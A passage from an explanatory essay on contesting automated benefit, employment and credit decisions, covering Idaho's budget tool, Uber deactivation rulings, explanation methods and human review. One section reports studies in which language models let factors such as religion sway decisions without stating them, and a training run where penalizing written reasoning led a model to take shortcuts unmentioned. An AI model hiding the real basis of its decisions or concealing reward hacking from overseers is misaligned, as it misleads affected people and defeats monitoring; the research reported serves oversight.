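In November 2024, Winmill appointed Ruby Moore, who runs a disability advocacy office in Georgia, as *special master*, an outside expert who helps carry out a court's orders. By September 2025 the state was considering three assessment tools and expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). But in January 2026, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the state as "back to square one" and still looking for a new budget model.

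That overview attributes the setback to a court order to find a completely different model. Winmill gives a more accurate account, in which Dale declined to keep the manual secret and AAIDD preferred to leave. The legislature has since cut payments to home support providers by $21.8 million. The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that some lawmakers justified the cut by saying that earlier raises were partly for the tool that never came into use. Participants won the dispute over disclosure and kept their protected budgets, but nine years after the settlement they still had no reliable replacement for a tool that a judge had found unconstitutional.

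A state can reduce this risk by asking, before it signs a contract, whether claimants will be able to see the scoring instructions. Idaho had little leverage after spending years preparing to use the SIS-A. The ACLU of Idaho says that 20 states and the District of Columbia use the scale, so AAIDD could lose one customer and still have many others. AAIDD would find it harder to refuse if several of those states demanded the same disclosure clause.

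### Houston's teachers and Arkansas's home care

Houston's school district hired the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised students' test results, and used these scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS kept its formula secret, so even the district could not check it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce the scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than the teachers did.

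The court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. A person can therefore have a right to check a formula even if a court does not find it irrational.

Correcting a teacher's score was also much harder than correcting K.C.'s budget. The district said that changing one teacher's data would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's scores. K.C.'s budget depended on her own answers and a fixed list of amounts, so an official could correct her age without affecting anyone else. When a score depends on how other people performed, a person needs not only their own inputs and a description of the method, but also someone who can rerun the program on everybody's data, which in Houston included students' test records.

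The Houston judge handled trade secrecy differently from Winmill and Dale. He thought SAS could keep its method secret, but that the district should stop using the scores for high-stakes decisions if secret scores could not satisfy due process. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Ending the use of secret scores does not require the vendor's cooperation, but it works best when the agency has another way to make the decision. A school can observe a teacher's lessons, whereas Idaho would still have needed a way to set about 3,600 budgets. The teachers, unlike Uber drivers, also had constitutional rights in their jobs because a public body employed them.

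Disabled residents of Arkansas won a challenge to a home care algorithm on procedural grounds, without having to prove anything about how well the formula worked. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week. The new algorithm cut this to 32 although his condition had not changed, according to Brown, Richardson and colleagues in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. He and other residents argued that the state had not followed the required procedure for adopting a rule. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments first, and Arkansas had not properly told people that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgment about hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs in 2017, and in 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using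 the algorithm until it had followed the proper procedure.

A state can get around this argument by publishing the same formula, inviting comments and adopting it again. Arkansas tried to bring its algorithm back through an emergency rule, which the judge blocked, and later moved to a different assessment. Public comment also comes too early for most claimants, who do not yet know what their own hours will be. But it lets experts examine a formula before it reduces anyone's care. During the Arkansas litigation, lawyers learned that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which lowered many people's hours. If the state had published the scoring rules and a few worked examples, a doctor or a disability group might have noticed the mistake before the cuts began.

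### What an agency can disclose

| Disclosure | An error it can reveal | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers and scores | The assessor recorded the wrong living situation | Almost none |
| The weights, meaning the amount for each possible answer | The software used the wrong amount | Vendors' secrecy, or scores that depend on other people |
| The scoring instructions | The assessor rated a need too low | Copyright and coaching |
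| Validation results | The formula gives too little to people in one region | Someone has to do the testing |
| The code and underlying records, under a protective order | A programming mistake or a biased sample | The cost of an expert |

As with Florida's income figures, the software already stores the answers and weights, so an agency with a formula like Idaho's can print them in every notice. Printing the amounts for the other possible answers would also help. A family could then see how much changing "assistance" to "total support" would add, and decide whether an appeal was worth the effort.

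Validation results are the most neglected item on the list. An agency can publish how many records it used, how many it discarded and why, how often budgets turned out to be too low, and whether this happened more in some regions or to people with certain conditions. Publishing these figures doesn't reveal a vendor's code, and it doesn't identify anyone if the agency leaves out very small groups. Claimants cannot produce the figures themselves. Idaho's employees knew that the tool would fail some people, but participants had no way to know this from their budget sheets.

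The state could measure need independently by choosing participants at random and having experienced staff assess their needs without seeing the tool's figure. This would answer any objection that it cannot tell whether a budget is too low. If about 10 percent of the 3,600 budgets are inadequate, the state could use roughly 350 such reviews to estimate the share to within three percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. That is substantial work, but the state already assesses all 3,600 people every year. Some cases would need a second opinion because reviewers can also make mistakes.

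Protective orders are best kept for code, other people's records and copyrighted tests. They let an expert look for faults without making the material public, but the Houston expert's failure suggests that access should include the data and a way to run the program. They are a poor way to disclose the formula itself. If the 12 Idaho residents had accepted the state's confidentiality offer, they might have been able to contest their own budgets, but they could not have shared what they learned about the formula with the thousands of other participants whose budgets it set.

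An agency that keeps its fraud-detection weights secret can still publish how often its flags are wrong and let an expert examine the weights under a protective order. Published weights help a claimant only when each has a clear meaning, as the amount for age did on K.C.'s sheet. A machine-learned model may combine thousands of weights in ways that change from one person to the next, so no one could tell from a full list what to dispute.

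## Explaining decisions made by machine-learned and language models

A claimant with a fraud score needs a shorter explanation than a list of thousands of weights. The kind of explanation that would help depends on whether the decision rests on a false input, a misapplied rule, an irrelevant factor such as the claimant's neighborhood, or an unreliable model, whose scores are often wrong even when every input is correct. Each kind of explanation can reveal some of these errors and miss others.

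### One fraud score explained three ways

Suppose an unemployment office pauses payment on any claim that scores 60 points or more for fraud risk. Its program uses three yes-or-no facts: whether the claimant's reported wages differ from the employer's figure, whether another claim has the same address, and whether the claimant changed bank accounts in the past month. From past cases it has learned this formula, in which yes counts as 1 and no as 0:

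score = 10 + 30 × wages + 40 × address × account

A shared address and a new bank account add 40 points to a claimant's score only when they occur together. The software records both for Ana, an invented claimant, along with a wage discrepancy, and gives her a score of 80. Her wages do differ slightly and she did change banks, but her address matches another claim only because the software dropped her apartment number.

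A **counterfactual explanation** states what change in the facts would have reversed the decision. To find one, the office changes one of Ana's facts, runs the program again and checks whether the score falls below 60. Removing the wage difference lowers her score to 50, and removing either the shared address or the new account lowers it to 40, so there are three true counterfactuals. If the office's letter gives only the one about the bank account, Ana learns that switching banks counted against her, but not that her address is wrong, and she may think the bank account is irrelevant. The office could easily list all three, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have too many counterfactuals to list, so someone has to choose which ones the claimant sees.

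A **feature attribution** divides the score among the inputs. The office starts with a claimant for whom all three answers are no and who scores 10, then changes the answers to Ana's one at a time and records how many points each change adds. The wage difference always adds 30. Of the shared address and the new account, whichever is changed later adds 40 and the other adds nothing, so each adds 20 on average across all possible orders. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the 70 points that separate Ana from the starting claimant.

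The attribution would show Ana that her address counted, but it would mislead her about the effect of correcting it. Correcting the address would remove 40 of her 80 points, because the new account adds nothing without it. The attribution gives the address only 20 points, so she might expect a correction to leave her with 60, which still pauses her payment, and not bother to appeal.

The office could instead use a **simple interpretable model**, such as a card that gives 20 points for the wage difference, 30 for the shared address and 20 for the new account, with the same cutoff of 60. Because the card scores each fact separately, Ana can subtract the 30 points for the address from her total of 70 and see that she would have 40 without it. In this example, the card pauses the same claims as the learned formula, those with all three facts, so the office would lose no accuracy.

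Agencies may have to give up some accuracy to use a model people can read. Rane (2025), in *Position*, notes that a shallow decision tree can resemble a flowchart an official might follow, but that trees usually predict better as they get deeper and harder to read. The law professor Brandon Garrett argues for interpretable models anyway, because a black box "offers no notice," according to Duke Law (2026). An agency can measure the loss in accuracy by testing a points card and a complex model on the same past cases before it buys either.

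Ana could not learn from any of these explanations how often the program is wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and the program flags 90 of them along with 5 percent of the honest claimants. Then 495 of the 585 people it flags, or about 85 percent, are innocent. Ana cannot work this out from her own file, but the office can by investigating a sample of claims.

### Different reasons for the same decision

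| How the office explains Ana's score | Wages | Address | Account | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned formula, changing one fact at a time | 30 | 40 | 40 | Address or account |
| Learned formula, Shapley values | 30 | 20 | 20 | Wages |
| Points card | 20 | 30 | 20 | Address |

Both explanations of the learned formula are arithmetically correct. Changing one fact at a time measures how far the score would fall, while Shapley values divide the total among the facts. The points card makes the same decisions as the formula but gives a different main reason from the Shapley values. An agency that can choose its method after a decision can therefore choose the reason that is hardest to rebut. Fixing the method in advance and publishing it would be fairer.

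Equally accurate models can reach different decisions. If two models each get 900 of 1,000 past claims right, but make their mistakes on different claims, they disagree about 200 claims. Some claimants would then lose their payments only because the agency bought one model rather than the other.

### Asking a language model what would change its answer

An official can ask a language model for the reasons behind its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are accurate. They chose problems small enough to check completely, such as predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 from facts like age and education. They ran seven models on every possible combination of facts, 1,920 of them in the income task, so they knew exactly where each model's prediction changed. Then they asked each model to alter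 the facts enough to reverse its prediction, and gave it the altered facts in a new conversation.

When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in a task about heart disease it overshot the smallest change that would work by an average of half the data's range. Asked to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, their average success rate fell from 97 percent to 36 percent.

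Either mistake would hurt a benefits claimant. It may be true that they would qualify if they had no income, but knowing this doesn't help them. If they are wrongly told that they would qualify if they earned $50 less, they might give up a shift for nothing. Companies have released much stronger models since this experiment, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on the task. An agency can avoid the problem by searching for the smallest change that would alter the decision itself, running the model repeatedly on altered files as the researchers did.

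### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can be persuasive but omit a factor that changed the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affect models' decisions but rarely appear in their stated reasoning. They gave models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In a test of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two versions of an application got different decisions, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. An applicant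 rejected this way could argue about debt on appeal without learning that a sentence about religion had changed the decision.

The researchers also had seven models decide which job candidates to interview, using 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions. Making a candidate's Spanish more prominent raised one model's acceptance rate by 4 points, but that model usually didn't cite Spanish as a reason. The other six cited Spanish too often for the researchers to count it as a hidden factor. Several models also favored women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points.

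These effects are small, and about a third of the effects the researchers reported across all the tasks had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero. A hidden factor may also be legitimate, since a job may require Spanish. But an effect of 3.7 points changes the outcome for at least 370 of every 10,000 applicants. No applicant could detect it from one decision, but an agency can by running thousands of paired files through the model before using it.

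*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. It covers 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
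| In neither | 11.8% |

The final answer left out the hint in about two-thirds of cases, while the reasoning mentioned it in nearly nine out of ten. An agency that saves only the final text therefore discards useful evidence. But these figures come partly from keyword searches, and a model may mention a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts the reasoning as faithful only if it shows that the hint was a reason for the answer, so mentioning the hint to dismiss it does not count.

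*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes three tests of whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. The reasoning is *sufficient* if it settles the answer, *complete* if the original question adds little information about the answer once the reasoning is known, and *necessary* if altering the reasoning changes the answer. These tests can expose a model that takes a hint directly from the question without mentioning it, but they might miss what happened in the loan example. Religion seems to have changed how the model described the debt, and that description could then have settled the decision. The reasoning could pass all three tests and still not reveal why the model described the same debt in two ways.

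Training can make models leave more out of their written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

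This run was small, did not contribute to any released model, and had nothing to do with benefits. But agencies that want a vendor's model to stop mentioning neighborhoods or religion have reason to be cautious, because penalizing such mentions may teach the model to leave these factors out of its written reasoning while still using them. Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

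Other training methods may make reasoning more informative. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a planted hint leads two models to the wrong answer. The model trained by a new method identifies the hint in its reasoning, while the model trained by a rival method uses it without mentioning it. Even when a decision is wrong, an explanation that identifies the misleading document would help a claimant know what to dispute.

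### Records and reruns

An agency can also give people evidence that does not depend on the accuracy of the model's own explanations. It can save the exact file that the model received so that the person can look for false entries. It can require each decision to cite the pages of the file and the legal rule that support it. An official can then check that they do support it, even if they did not influence the model. The agency can also correct a disputed fact and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

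A rerun would settle Ana's case quickly, because her score would drop to 40. Rerunning a language model takes more care, since many choose words partly at random. Suppose a model rejects a claim in 12 of 20 runs with the original file and in 2 of 20 with a corrected one. The error clearly mattered, but the original runs also show that the first decision depended partly on chance. A claimant can obtain this evidence that the model is unreliable without seeing anyone else's records. Each run should start in a new conversation, because Mayne and colleagues warn that including the earlier prediction can bias the result. The agency also needs the same version of the model, so its contract should keep that version available until the time for appeals has passed.

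| What the person gets | False input | Misapplied rule | Irrelevant factor | Unreliable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | If it names that input | Seldom | If it names that factor | No |
| Feature attribution | Often | Seldom | Often | No |
| Points card with the person's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A language model's own reasons | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not dependably | No |
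| The saved file | Yes | No | Shows what the model saw, not what it used | No |
| Cited evidence and rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reruns with changed facts | Shows whether it mattered | No | If someone thinks to vary it | If results differ between runs |
| Error rates from investigated cases | No | No | No | Yes |

An individual can get most of what they need from the saved file, the citations and a rerun. Irrelevant factors and unreliable models are harder to find without tests on many cases, and the agency or an outside auditor has to run those tests.

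### What European law requires in an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an adequate explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling of February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

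An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had violated the General Data Protection Regulation by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" or to explain adequately why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do to comply.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling, an organization that makes an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied," so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a form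 of counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for organizations that use language models. An explanation that the model writes after a decision may satisfy a reader without describing how it reached the decision, as in the loan example, and the organization would have trouble showing that the explanation is accurate. The ruling gives organizations a reason to avoid models that are hard to explain for decisions covered by Article 22, though it does not ban them.

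Under the ruling, an organization that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. According to an article on the German-language site datenschutz-notizen, the Austrian provision at issue was Section 4(6) of the country's data protection act.

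This procedure keeps a company from ruling on its own secrecy claim. But a person may still receive only part of the explanation, and an authority or judge who sees all of it may lack the expertise to notice what is wrong. The participants in Idaho, by contrast, sought to see the assessment manual themselves.

### Whether agencies should use models they cannot explain

*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advises agencies to consider contestability before they choose a technology. It says that if a decision could take away someone's benefit, designers must choose a technique that the person and their representative can understand. It adds that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability and that agencies should not use them where people have a right to contest decisions.

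Before launch, the agency should use real cases to test the process for challenging decisions, and involve claimants and their lawyers. It should record each version of the system, including the model's learned weights, and be able to abandon the system if people cannot contest its decisions effectively. Contracts should prevent vendors from using trade secrecy to block challenges. The group also wanted binding federal standards that would apply to states running federal programs, building on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

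The advice about abandoning a system is the hardest to follow because people still need decisions in the meantime, so an agency needs a replacement ready or enough staff to decide cases by hand. Testing the challenge process is much easier. An agency could put known errors into sample files and check whether claimants can find them using only the notice and explanation they would normally get.

Rane goes further and argues that current AI cannot guarantee due process, so governments should not use it for decisions that require it. The main problem with older scoring tools was secrecy, which disclosure could fix. Once Idaho released its budget formula, for example, people could check the calculations. Disclosure is not enough for the largest models, because even their developers cannot fully explain what caused a particular output. Rane considers language models especially risky because people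 may mistake their fluent explanations for the reasons that due process requires.

A strong objection to this argument is that nobody can trace the causes of a caseworker's decision through the caseworker's brain either, and people also give reasons that differ from what influenced them. The legal question is normally whether the evidence and the rules justify the decision. If a household's income is above the limit, the denial is correct however the software arrived at it. Rane responds that people share an understanding of the words they use and can be held accountable for lying. But a model is easier to examine than a caseworker in one respect, because an agency can rerun it on thousands of slightly different files.

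Landau and colleagues partly support the objection, saying that the logic of an automated process may or may not be useful to someone contesting a decision. Bellovin, a member of the group, makes a similar point in the slides *Contestability*, using *Barry v. Lyon* (2016). Michigan denied Walter Barry public assistance because a database wrongly indicated that he had an outstanding felony warrant. He and others sued, and a federal appeals court held that the state had denied them due process. To answer the accusation, Barry needed to know which warrant the state meant, and the database's source code would not have helped him.

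Justification is less helpful when the evidence could support either result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote plausible cases for both approving and rejecting an applicant with the same finances, so a reader could not tell from either one whether religion had influenced the decision. Rane criticizes *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that allowed judges to consider a secret risk score in sentencing as long as they had other reasons for the sentence. Rane argues that if the score makes no difference, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, someone should examine it. A score could be useful in general without changing a particular sentence, but the judge's other reasons cannot show whether it did, because the judge may have found them persuasive only after seeing the score.

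Justifying a decision also does not show that the agency chose fairly whom to investigate. If a fraud model sends investigators mainly to one neighborhood, they might find real violations there and miss identical ones elsewhere. Each resulting termination could still be justified on its own evidence. When a benefit has fixed criteria, a claimant can often ignore the model and argue from the record. But if officials have discretion, or a score determines whom they investigate, the agency also has to test the model for hidden factors, because no claimant can do that from a single file.

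## What makes human review real

An explanation helps a claimant only if somebody can act on it. Agencies and companies often promise that a person will review each decision or appeal. But a reviewer can correct an error only if they are independent of the first decision, have the authority to change it, have access to the evidence and time to read it, and do not start by assuming the computer is right.

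### What a reviewer needs

*Goldberg* bars an official who took part in cutting off someone's welfare from deciding the appeal. The same concern applies when two employees check each other's work. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false fraud flags, and the company closes an account only if both agree. If they judge independently, 4 percent of false flags lead to a closure (0.2 × 0.2). If the second employee sees the first one's conclusion and goes along with nine out of ten of the mistakes, the figure is 18 percent, only slightly lower than the 20 percent with a single reviewer.

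Idaho's hearing officers listened to appeals but could not change a budget. Some reviewers have the authority to change a decision but rarely use it. In 2014, Poland's job centers began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). That rate would be reasonable if the program were nearly always right, so it does not by itself prove that clerks missed errors. But clerks had little time for each person and some feared trouble with their supervisors, so the low rate is weak evidence that they agreed with the program.

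A reviewer also needs evidence beyond the computer's conclusion, and systems without audit trails, which Citron criticized, provide none. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), a comparison of national laws, Ferrari Zumbini calls the ability to reconstruct a program's steps *traceability*. She notes that Italy has required it of public bodies' AI since 2025. But records are not enough if they contain errors. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person checked the result. German law addresses this problem by requiring officials to consider relevant information that the affected person provides and the software cannot process.

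Looking into a result takes time. An employee who must close 400 files in a 40-hour week has six minutes for each, which may be enough to compare two names but not to call a driver, wait for a document and read it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Under English law, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. More than 900 people who ran or worked in British post offices were convicted, many of them on the basis of shortfalls shown by Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. The defendants had no access to the records that might have proved the fault. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute. Washington State's just cause standard instead requires the company to justify a driver's deactivation. This is the more sensible rule for a fraud flag, because a program that looks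 for something rare can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Three drivers Uber never spoke to

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a company's claim of human review in unusual detail in three linked rulings on April 4, 2023. Two concerned Uber and one concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. The most important was about four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and whose accounts it had permanently deactivated. Only one of them got a message describing the alleged fraud.

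Uber said that software had only started the process. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, the program looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention, partly because both employees had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

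The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed. The team worked in Krakow, Poland, and Uber could not show that it had contacted three of the drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The judges concluded that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act." The three decisions were therefore based solely on automated processing, and Uber had violated Article 22 of the GDPR.

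The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The judges found that the interview made real human involvement plausible enough.

An interview is a good test because it can bring in facts the software did not have. But it doesn't show that the reviewer was willing to change the result, since a company could interview every driver and still confirm every flag. The missing figures would be better evidence, especially the share of flags the team rejected and the reasons it gave.

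The judges ordered Uber to give the three drivers the personal data behind the deactivations, so they could check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. Uber also had to explain the automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal scholar's commentary on all three rulings, reports that the explanation had to cover the factors the company took into account and their relative weight "at an aggregate level," in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The judges replied that secrecy might justify holding back some information, but not all. They also granted most of the other requests, including one about the score Ola used to estimate the probability of fraud.

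Metikoš criticizes the judges' holding that the right to this explanation covers only solely automated decisions. The text of the GDPR is ambiguous, and Austria's data protection authority had read it more broadly in 2020. Under the judges' reading, a company that can prove real human involvement has less to explain about its software, even if the software had a large influence. The fourth driver lost both the claim about human review and the claim for information. Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted later, partly fills this gap for high-risk systems.

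The drivers won their case but did not get their explanation. On October 5, 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the automated part. It owed the two drivers €584,000, or 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day, with no upper limit, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

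### The fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a case involving a different group of drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and concerned deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. Software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed them if their ratings stayed low.

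Uber disputes the last point, saying it never automated permanent deactivations and that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to Reuters extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the regulator found Uber had since stopped the violations, and that Uber has appealed the fine.

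The 2023 ruling concerned drivers who had lost their accounts for good. The fine extends it to temporary blocks, which most of the regulator's findings were about. If the fine survives the appeal, a platform can't easily defend an automatic suspension by promising that a person will review it later, since the driver earns nothing from the app in the meantime. But waiting for a review before suspending an account will sometimes let fraud continue, because a fraud team that works office hours can't review a flag at three in the morning, and a stolen account can do a lot of damage by nine. A platform could limit that damage by holding back a suspicious payment while the driver keeps working, and by suspending accounts immediately only when a person on call has reviewed the case.

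In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch regulator argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). But in a survey the regulator published in April 2026, almost 40 percent of Dutch residents did not know they could insist on a person's involvement, so reviews that happen only on request will miss many of them.

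The foundation WIE International is now pursuing a collective action against Uber that tests how far Article 22 reaches. An extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that the article also covers software that sets drivers' pay and chooses who is offered each ride. A person could not approve each of those decisions in the seconds available. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to qualify for one of the article's exceptions or change how it makes these decisions.

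### How people treat a computer's advice

Experiments confirm that wrong advice from a computer can mislead people who would have done better alone. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled results from studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. But doctors have different training and incentives from benefits officials, and the results of research on public decisions are more mixed.

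*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three samples, which comprised 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. They may still have deferred too much to both kinds of advice. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks in Dutch childcare benefits had made them more alert.

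Reviewers can also fail to notice discrimination in the advice they receive. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. They saw candidates individually, which makes it hard to spot a bias that appears only across many cases.

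How well people review automated decisions also depends on how much work a correction takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labeling task. Some had to supply the right answer whenever they flagged a mistake, and this made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. An agency creates the same incentive to accept wrong suggestions if it requires reviewers to write a justification for overruling its software but not for agreeing with it.

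The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the software should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information from callers and county records, while Uber's reviewers had no comparable information when they did not speak to drivers.

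But people also overrule a computer when it is right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, with most of their overrides no better than random, while the other 10 percent performed better than the algorithm. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases, seems to point the other way. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the score did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, and that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judges. Whether a reviewer helps evidently depends on the program and the reviewer, so an agency has to measure both.

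A simple formula shows what to measure. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong before review, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and b the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × b

Suppose 10 percent of decisions are wrong, and reviewers correct half of these but wrongly overturn 5 percent of the correct ones. The error rate falls only to 9.5 percent. If reviewers wrongly overturn 6 percent of the correct decisions, the error rate rises to 10.4 percent.

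| Decisions reviewed (invented figures) | Wrong before review | Correct ones spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| All decisions | 10% | 6% | 10.4% |
| Appealed decisions only | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |

The same reviewers do far more good on appeals if people with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal. The formula treats all errors alike, but wrongly overturning a correct termination, which means paying someone who does not qualify, usually does less harm than leaving a qualified person without an income. An agency can therefore reasonably accept some extra mistaken payments to avoid wrongful terminations.

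### When software drafts the appeal decision

People may expect a person to handle their appeal if a computer made the original decision. In 2024, Nevada's employment department arranged for Google to build a tool that would draft decisions in unemployment appeals, at a cost of about $1.4 million. A language model would read the hearing transcript and the documents, compare them with the law and earlier decisions, and write a recommended ruling. Officials hoped to clear a backlog. They said the tool could write a draft in about five minutes, while a *referee*, the official who decides the appeal, took several hours, as Feathers reported in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024).

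The main check is the referee, who officials said would review every draft before it went out. Lawyers at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, doubted that careful review would leave much of the promised saving. Their doubt was reasonable, because people speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who heard the testimony already knows some of the case and may quickly notice a missing fact. But language models are very good at writing plausible drafts, and a referee with a large backlog may check only whether the draft sounds right.

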